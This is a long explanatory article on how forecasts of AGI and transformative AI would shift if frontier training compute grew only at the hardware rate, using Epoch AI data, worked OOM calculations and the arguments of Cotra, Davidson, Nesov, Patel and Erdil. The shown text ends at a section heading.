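# How AGI forecasts change if frontier training compute grows only as fast as hardware improves

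## Why frontier training compute grows fourfold a year

Developers train frontier AI models, the largest of their time, by running arithmetic operations on specialised chips, often for months. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, its flagship model of 2020, and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Training compute therefore grew almost seventyfold between the two models in under three years, or about 4.5-fold a year.

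Most of this growth has come from developers spending more each year, and the rest from better chips. If developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year. How much later would the most powerful forms of AI then arrive? And how much of the delay could better algorithms, or AI systems that do AI research, make up?

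Forecasts rely heavily on compute. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Forecasters who extend the historical trend in capabilities into the 2030s therefore also assume, often without mentioning it, that the trend in spending will continue.

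The forecasts concern two milestones. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. A system that could learn any desk job as well as a capable new employee would count. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that ran research laboratories and multiplied the rate of economic growth would be transformative even if it lacked other human skills, so the two milestones could arrive at different dates.

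Better algorithms also bring both dates closer. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, stated as a multiplier. If progress is threefold, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁵ this year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. A developer with four times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Because these multipliers soon become unwieldy, forecasters often count in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. A fivefold increase is 0.7 OOM.

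### Spending and hardware

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Chip *price-performance*, the computing power bought per inflation-adjusted dollar, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. For example, a new chip that does twice the work of the old one for a third more money improves price-performance by a factor of 1.5.

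Compute equals dollars multiplied by compute per dollar, so the growth rates of cost and price-performance should multiply to the growth rate of compute. They nearly do:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

In orders of magnitude, spending contributes 0.54 a year and hardware 0.17. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

The data are too rough to support such a close match, partly because the periods differ and partly because the price-performance figure covers all the AI chips that companies bought, for any purpose. Epoch AI calculated that figure by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, and fitting a trend through twelve quarters. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips took over the market. The trend's 90%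 confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Across that interval, the product ranges from 4.8 to 5.8, which is still within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for training compute.

Estimates of cost growth vary more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff expenses and found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplied by hardware's 1.49, this gives 3.6, which leaves some of the fourfold growth in compute unexplained. Even on this older estimate, spending contributes more than twice as much as hardware does.

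*Hardware-rate growth* is the growth in training compute that comes from better price-performance alone, with budgets held flat. At Epoch's rate, a developer that spends $500 million on a training run every year would get 1.49 times as much compute the second year. A tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with about 17 months on the trend since 2020.

Epoch AI broke down the growth in compute for frontier models since 2018, and found that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because for many models it knows only some of the three quantities. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third, although Epoch expects runs to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Using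 more chips or running them for longer costs more, since a developer pays for every hour that each chip is in use. Part of the gain in chip speed also comes from buying more expensive chips. Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, but at about 5.5 times the price, so the gain per dollar is much smaller than the gain per chip.

### Fourfold or fivefold

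Writers on AI quote both fourfold and fivefold annual growth, and both figures come largely from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Epoch found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at their release, growth was 5.3 times a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. For the largest language models, it was about 5 times a year from mid-2020 on, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch recommended summarising these rates as 4 to 5 times a year.

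It also checked the range against known models. Growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 implies that the largest model should have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December. Growth of 5 times a year implies 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released in those two months, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, so both fall between the two projections.

The current estimate of fivefold annual growth comes from a trend through the language models that ranked among the five largest at any time since 2020. A cruder method, drawing a line from GPT-3 to the largest training run now on record, gives about 4.2 times a year. Over five years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by roughly 1,000 and fivefold growth by roughly 3,000. Growth at the hardware rate of 1.49 times a year would multiply it by about seven, so slowing to that rate would be a drastic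 change on either estimate.

A bigger weakness is that data on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Developers of these models rarely publish training details. The largest known training run is still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but there is no public record of a run that size. Cost data have the same gap. Epoch's estimates of the most expensive run to date, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a rise of more than sixtyfold. Missing estimates probably explain much of that shortfall,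 but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

The best model is also not always the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI could improve on its own model with a smaller run. Training starts with a long phase called pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and then moves to post-training, in which developers refine its behaviour. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to post-train models to reason at length, which cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance to roughly a tenth, and OpenAI focused on post-training. Epoch expected the saving to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Still, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the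 largest models, some of them no better, followed the fivefold trend.

### One run, one lab, the world

A lab can train a smaller model while its total use of compute rises sharply. Some of that total goes to serving customers, and some is *experiment compute*, which researchers use to test ideas, for example by trying two training recipes on small models before choosing one for a large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites heavy spending on such experiments in its account of why very large models were scarce in 2025. *Research compute* is experiment compute plus training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI devoted about half its compute to research in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, when most of the research compute went to experiments.

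These quantities grow at different enough rates that substituting one for another can make a forecast wrong. The usual unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest single training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| The world's stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
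| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable for any lab because the company disclosed its data centers' power draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to a rise from about 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Other labs may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth in sales of new chips has slowed since 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year.

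The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips in two ways. A developer can train for longer, which gets more computation from the same chips, or use a larger share of the chips that exist. Neither the length of a run nor a developer's share can grow forever, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes the point about shares explicitly. In the long run, the largest training runs can therefore grow only about as fast as the industry's total supply of computing power.

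That supply depends on budgets, which cannot keep multiplying at the present rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If the cost of a frontier run started there in 2025 and multiplied by 3.5 each year, it would reach $260 billion in 2030 and exceed the world's current annual output in 2035. The industry's total investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead the construction. Labs can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In one Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year for their compute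 to keep quadrupling annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

### Three views of a slowdown

People who accept that spending must level off disagree about what would follow. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. In his view, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050. If AI has not reached the crucial capabilities before spending levels off, he expects the wait could be very long.

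On another view, capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows too. One measure of capability is a model's *time horizon*. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. If horizons had been doubling every six months and compute began growing by half as many orders of magnitude a year, each doubling would take about a year.

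The third view is that AI takes over AI research before compute growth slows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones for this. An *Automated Coder* could replace all of a leading lab's programmers, but the lab would still need researchers to choose the experiments. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* could replace those researchers too. After that, there could be a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without more compute. For example, an AI system might find a better training method, and the stronger system trained with that method would find the next one sooner.

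Which view is right depends on the answers to four questions:

1. When will spending on compute stop rising fast? A late date leaves more time for AI to reach the decisive capabilities first.
2. How fast would compute grow on flat budgets? Small differences in the yearly rate compound into years of delay.
3. Do better algorithms depend on more compute? Economists would put this as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.
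4. Can AI researchers replace the missing compute? A lab with a million tireless AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips might choose its experiments far better, or might leave most of those researchers waiting for a turn on the machines.

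## How a slowdown changes a forecast: the basic calculation

A forecast based on compute treats a milestone as a distance and progress as a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need, counted in OOMs, and the speed is the number of OOMs they gain each year:

years to the milestone = OOMs still needed ÷ OOMs gained per year

Adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) is simpler than multiplying growth factors. A fourfold rise in training compute is 0.602 OOM, because 10 to the power of 0.602 is 4. A threefold gain from better algorithms is 0.477 OOM. If developers achieve both in a year, they gain 1.08 OOMs.

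Now suppose budgets stop rising and training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the low end of the range for hardware. Compute then adds 0.146 OOM a year instead of 0.602. The total also depends on whether algorithms keep improving threefold a year or slow down along with compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as falling in proportion to compute growth. On that assumption, algorithms would improve only 1.3-fold a year.

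| OOMs gained per year | From compute | From algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 0.602 | 0.477 | 1.08 |
| After it, if algorithms are unaffected | 0.146 | 0.477 | 0.62 |
| After it, under proportional slowing | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.26 |

Progress falls by about two fifths if algorithms are unaffected and by three quarters under proportional slowing.

### Three worked cases

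This example uses a milestone that is 6 OOMs away in December 2026, which means developers need a million times the effective compute they have then. The 6 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real distance to AGI or transformative AI. At 1.08 OOMs a year, developers reach the milestone in 5.6 years, in mid-2032.

If budgets stop rising at the end of 2028, developers gain 2.16 OOMs in the first two years and still need 3.84. At 0.62 OOM a year, the rest takes another 6.2 years and the milestone arrives in early 2035, while at 0.26 it takes 14.7 years and the milestone arrives in 2043. The slowdown therefore delays the milestone by either 2.6 years or 11, depending only on the assumption about algorithms.

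Closer milestones move much less:

| Distance in December 2026 | No slowdown | Algorithms unaffected | Proportional slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | late 2027 | late 2027 | late 2027 |
| 3 OOMs | late 2029 | spring 2030 | early 2032 |
| 6 OOMs | mid-2032 | early 2035 | 2043 |

Developers reach the milestone at 1 OOM before budgets level off, so its date does not change at all. At 3 OOMs, they have already covered most of the distance by the end of 2028, and the delay is seven months or 2.4 years. For any milestone that lies beyond the slowdown, the general rule is:

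delay = OOMs left when the slowdown begins × (1 ÷ new rate − 1 ÷ old rate)

With the rates above, each OOM left at the end of 2028 adds about eight months of delay if algorithms are unaffected and 2.9 years under proportional slowing. If budgets kept rising through 2029, the extra year at full speed would bring the 6-OOM milestone forward by about nine months if algorithms are unaffected, or three years under proportional slowing.

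Proportional slowing also makes the forecast far more sensitive to how fast hardware improves. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year on flat budgets instead of 1.4-fold, the 2043 date would become 2041, while the early 2035 date would move by only about three months.

The same arithmetic works for time horizons, with doublings in place of OOMs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, starts from OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. If each doubling took twice as long, AI would reach it another 4.8 years later. If METR had instead overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, AI would need one extra doubling, which takes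 0.6 years. That delay would be the same for any target horizon, whereas the delay from slower doubling grows with the number of doublings needed.

Those dates are obsolete, because frontier models passed a 39-minute horizon long ago. A slowdown would now cause a shorter delay, because fewer doublings remain. A one-month horizon is 4.4 doublings away from an eight-hour one, so halving METR's old growth rate would add 2.6 years instead of 4.8. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

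All of these cases are simplified. Budgets would probably level off over several years rather than on one date, in which case a forecaster has to add up each year's gain until the total reaches the requirement. The arithmetic also treats a gain from algorithms as a perfect substitute for the same gain in compute. Finally, it leaves out feedback from AI systems that speed up AI research, which would raise the number of OOMs gained per year as the milestone came closer.

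### From a single date to a probability

Because the distance is unknown, forecasters usually spread their probability over a range of distances. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will require no more than 6 further OOMs and considers every part of that range equally likely. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is then the number of OOMs gained that year divided by six, or 18% at the current rate. After the slowdown, it drops to 10% if algorithmic progress is unaffected and to 4% under proportional slowing.

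These percentages are shares of the original probability, as seen from December 2026. Someone who reaches January 2029 without AGI can rule out the first 2.16 OOMs and should raise their estimate for the year ahead. The chance of AGI in 2029 would then be 28% with no slowdown, 16% if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 7% under proportional slowing.

A slowdown delays the later dates in a forecast more than the earlier ones. Without a slowdown, the forecaster would give AGI a 72% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That falls to 57% if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 45% if it slows proportionally. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, corresponds to 3 OOMs, so it moves from late 2029 to spring 2030 in the first case and early 2032 in the second. The far end of the range moves from 2032 to 2035 in the first case and 2043 in the second.

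The slowdown affects more of a less confident forecaster's probability. If the requirement could lie anywhere in the next 12 OOMs, the yearly chance of reaching it is 9% before the slowdown and 5% or 2% once the slowdown begins. At the end of 2028, 82% of this forecaster's probability still lies ahead, compared with 64% for the forecaster with the narrower range.

A model that Epoch AI published in 2023 shows a similar pattern with more realistic inputs. Epoch projected spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress, multiplied them to get effective compute, and compared the result with a wide range of possible requirements for transformative AI. By simulating thousands of futures, a modeller can count how often effective compute exceeds the requirement by a given year. Spending in the model grows fast, slows as it nears a ceiling, and then grows only as fast as the world economy. Epoch's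 80% interval for the ceiling was 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for one training run at 2023 output.

With Epoch's default settings, the chance of transformative AI was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. It rose by about 8 percentage points a year on average up to 2030, but by only 1.4 points a year over the next two decades. The median date was 2029, but there was a 10% chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2084. This long tail is due partly to the ceiling on spending and partly to the limits Epoch set on how far algorithms and specialised hardware could improve.

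### Spending growth in earlier models

Even before the current boom began, forecasters were assuming in their models that budgets would level off. Ajeya Cotra released the best-known example, the *Draft report on AI timelines*, in 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most people call it the biological anchors report, because Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute a transformative model would need. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

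Cotra's estimates of the training compute needed ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. The lowest was based on the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, with some adjustments. The highest was based on all the computation performed by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra put 65% of her weight on three estimates in between, for neural networks that match the brain's processing power, with central values from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. She reserved another 10% for the possibility that every estimate was too low.

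Cotra calculated the speed by multiplying three trends. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, double every two years until about 2040, and then grow more slowly until it hit a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, spending could grow only with GDP, at about 3% a year. Cotra based the ceiling on a comparison with national megaprojects. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 analysis of Cotra's model, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme cost around 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and Cotra expected AI to be worth more.

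From 2025 on, these trends add up to roughly 0.4 OOM a year, with about two fifths coming from spending. Cotra therefore expected spending growth to slow sharply in 2025, to about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates don't show that slowdown yet, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Her starting level of spending was more accurate, at about twice Epoch's estimate of what Grok 4 cost in 2025.

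Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tested how much Cotra's date depended on spending, using predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Compute would then grow about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than hardware is improving today. When Hadshar put these predictions into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of arrival by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

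However, the forty-year delay does not reflect the slowdown alone. The superforecasters also started from a much lower level of spending, which lengthened the delay. They put the largest training run in 2024 at only $35 million, a figure real spending had already passed when Hadshar compared the forecasts. But they also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, which shortened the delay.

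Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, added the missing feedback. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them would require 4 OOMs more effective compute. At the rates used above, that increase takes 3.7 years before a slowdown, and 6.4 or 15 years after one. It takes less time in Davidson's model because AI that can do some of the tasks in AI research helps find better algorithms and design better chips.

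Davidson's default settings already include a slowdown. World output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on computer chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for AI training by 55%, until that last share reaches a limit of 10%. Spending on training therefore almost doubles every year until the limit is reached around 2029, then grows by about a quarter a year. Davidson also assumed that investors would eventually "wake up" to the value of advanced AI and spend far more, so progress in AI could end a slowdown.

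Epoch AI's GATE model also combines a compute requirement, estimated as in Cotra's report, with a feedback loop from automated research. The AI Futures Project compared these models in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with its original settings, and a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE gave 2034 with its median settings.

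That large revision came mostly from algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculated that Cotra and Davidson had assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's data, it put actual growth at 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with a threefold gain from algorithms. Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress to be cautious.

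The retrospective attributes to Cotra a growth rate of 0.56 OOMs a year, while the actual rate was 1.03. It puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at roughly 12 OOMs. If growth were constant, developers would cover that distance in about 22 years at the rate attributed to Cotra and in about 12 at the actual rate, which moves the date of AGI from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. The true error may be larger, since Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold growth a year.

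The error matters even more if budgets stop rising. If training compute grew only as fast as hardware improves, effective compute would grow by 0.26 OOM a year at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the same as under proportional slowing now. At the rate measured since, threefold a year, it would grow by 0.62 OOM a year, provided that algorithms can keep improving that fast without a growing supply of compute.

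## The view that progress would then take decades

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, from spring 2025, makes the most detailed case for a very long delay. Nesov tracks training systems (all the chips a developer assembles to train a frontier model) and their purchase cost. This is much higher than the cost of a single training run, which uses the system for only a few months.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost of equipment |
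|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of these systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Their cost rose 2.35 times a year between 2024 and 2026. If costs keep rising at that pace, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks only a transformative commercial success could pay for. These figures exclude buildings, power and cooling, which cost about another $15 billion at Abilene, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

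If budgets level off at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. Training systems will become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

The arithmetic is right. Growth of 3.55 times a year gives a 2,000-fold increase in six years, and growth of 1.4 times a year takes 22.6 years to reach the same total. The 1.4 figure for hardware fits the period from 2024 to 2026, when speed grew 3.3 times a year, since 3.3 divided by 2.35 is 1.4. Dividing 3.55 by 2.35 gives 1.5 instead, but those two rates cover different periods. The end date is fairly sensitive to the hardware rate. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.49, the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete in 2047, and Nesov himself moved the date to about 2045 in an exchange about chip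 supply and profit margins.

Nesov cares about repeating the increase because he thinks AI progress is roughly logarithmic in resources, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar improvement. On that view, progress on flat budgets would continue at a little over a quarter of its earlier speed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the slowdown would take two or three years to become obvious.

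The forecast applies only if AI falls short, technically and commercially, until about 2030. Nesov wrote in the discussion of the post that he did not particularly expect this but could not confidently rule it out. Commercial success looks more likely now than it did then. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800% in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026.

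Nesov's newer estimates also show a milder slowdown. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), the largest models use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Compute grows 3.9 times a year until 2028 and then 2.2 times a year until 2031, still well above the hardware rate. The 2031 model would use over four times the compute Nesov had previously expected for models trained on the $140 billion systems, partly because the newer estimates assume that developers train in a less precise number format, in which chips run faster. These are an outsider's estimates based on chip deliveries and power supply, and developers have not confirmed them.

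### The supply of text

Nesov supports the compute argument with a second limit, on data. Pre-training compute is proportional to the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text multiplied by the number of *parameters* (the model's adjustable values). To make the best use of more compute, developers have to increase both in the same proportion, so the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute.

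The amount of text needed depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best, and Meta later found that about 40 was best for its Llama 3 model. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on any given token. This saves compute but increases the need for data. If one parameter in 32 is active, the ideal ratio is roughly six times Llama 3's, or 240 tokens per active parameter.

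At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ needs 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering, and the largest datasets developers had disclosed when Nesov wrote held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text helps. In experiments on smaller datasets, five passes over the same text were almost as good as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes remained somewhat useful. But Nesov doubted that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times would work well for a 2028 model.

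The shortage of text would make a compute slowdown worse. A further 2,000-fold increase in compute would require about 45 times as much text, or some 63,000 trillion tokens. Nesov therefore expected the growth in compute up to 2050 to improve pre-trained models less than the same growth from 2022 to 2028.

By late 2026 the data shortage has probably only just begun. In his newer estimates, Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. This is enough for the models of 2026, but the ideal amount would be 1.75 times as large for models in 2027, 4.5 times in 2028 and 15 times in 2031. Developers can respond by repeating the data and making the model larger than would otherwise be ideal. For 2031 this means about four passes through the data and a model four times the otherwise ideal size.

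The data shortage seems to slow progress only modestly at first. Nesov estimates that with unlimited data, the 2028 model would have 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 model, with a factor of 15 from more compute and a factor of 2 from activating a smaller share of the parameters. He guesses that the shortage reduces the total to 20 times, which removes about an eighth of the two years' progress, measured in orders of magnitude. This figure is very uncertain because developers keep the size of their datasets secret and may find substitutes in video or model-generated text.

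### What reinforcement learning adds

Nesov's other supporting premise concerns post-training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. If RLVR can create new abilities, developers can put their compute into it when text runs short. If it only draws out abilities that the *base model*, the product of pre-training, already has, the limits of pre-training remain.

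In early 2025 there was some evidence that RLVR only draws out abilities a model already has. Researchers had brought ordinary models to a level similar to that of RLVR-trained models by training them on just 1,000 written examples of reasoning, which seems too few to teach much that is new. Another team varied the number of attempts models got at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better after RLVR when they had only a few attempts, but the base model overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. More training did not move this crossover upwards, so Nesov suggested that the base model's score there might be a ceiling for RLVR.

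Such a ceiling would still leave room for useful progress. A base model that succeeds once in 400 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt was right, and RLVR can train it to succeed routinely. But on many important tasks, base models were not reliable even when given 400 attempts. Nesov also acknowledged AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as a counterexample, because it acquired its skill through reinforcement learning alone. He expected the question to be mostly resolved by 2028.

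Evidence since then has gone against the premise. Relatively small models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems after RLVR, and larger ones have solved open research problems. Nesov now thinks RLVR does more than draw out existing abilities, and calls it the only way that language models learn deep skills. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from Greenblatt's employer Redwood Research, described similar progress in software. It predicted that by the end of the year models would have time horizons of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

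A narrower version of the premise still holds, because the models still need a supply of tasks. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing power, running for three months at a cost of about $3 billion, could produce 300 trillion tokens of attempts. At 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens per task, that is enough for about a billion tasks, far more than people could write by hand, so models would have to create most of them. Work that nobody can check quickly is harder to turn into tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in its evidence the fact that AI still struggles to run a business.

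### This decade or much later

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that training compute could not keep growing fourfold a year beyond this decade because of limits on chips, electricity and even the share of GDP available for training. After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easy discoveries. Patel concluded that "the yearly probability of AGI craters."

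This view was compatible with fairly early dates. Patel gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person does by 2032. He thought the main obstacle to AGI was the inability to learn on the job, which more compute would not obviously fix. But if AI still could not do this by the early 2030s, he thought the world might stay relatively normal into the 2040s.

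Patel has since changed his forecast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was still moderately pessimistic about the short term. He questioned why labs would need to train models on one office skill after another if they were close to building a human-like learner. On November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. His main reason is that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

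The new forecast leaves the 2025 argument about the 2030s mostly unchanged. Patel moved most of his probability to the years before compute growth has to slow, so the later years matter less to his forecast. He also still rejects the idea that current models could do all white-collar work in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### Compute for running AI workers

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all the work that people can do remotely, even with growing budgets. Part of his argument rests on revenue trends, but it also depends on compute in two ways.

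Erdil doubts that better algorithms can replace compute. He thinks that finding them requires compute for experiments, and that most of the important discoveries work only at large scale. If so, a developer whose compute stopped growing would have fewer useful discoveries left to make. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

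His other point concerns the compute needed to run trained AI workers. AI far outperforms people at arithmetic, but its advantage is less than tenfold at tasks that involve many steps and decisions. Erdil therefore assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain, humanity's total is roughly 10²⁵. All Nvidia data-center chips at the end of 2024 provided about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth of that total.

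Erdil projected that if prices kept falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in 20 years, about ten times the total for all human brains. The industry's current investment of about $1 trillion a year would then buy roughly 10²⁵, so even on flat budgets, computing power would match that total in the mid-2040s. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by about seven years if price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. Both dates depend heavily on the estimate of a single brain's computing power and on the assumption that AI uses computing power no better than people do.

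By November 2026, Erdil had moved his median forecast for full automation to 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### When the wait would really take decades

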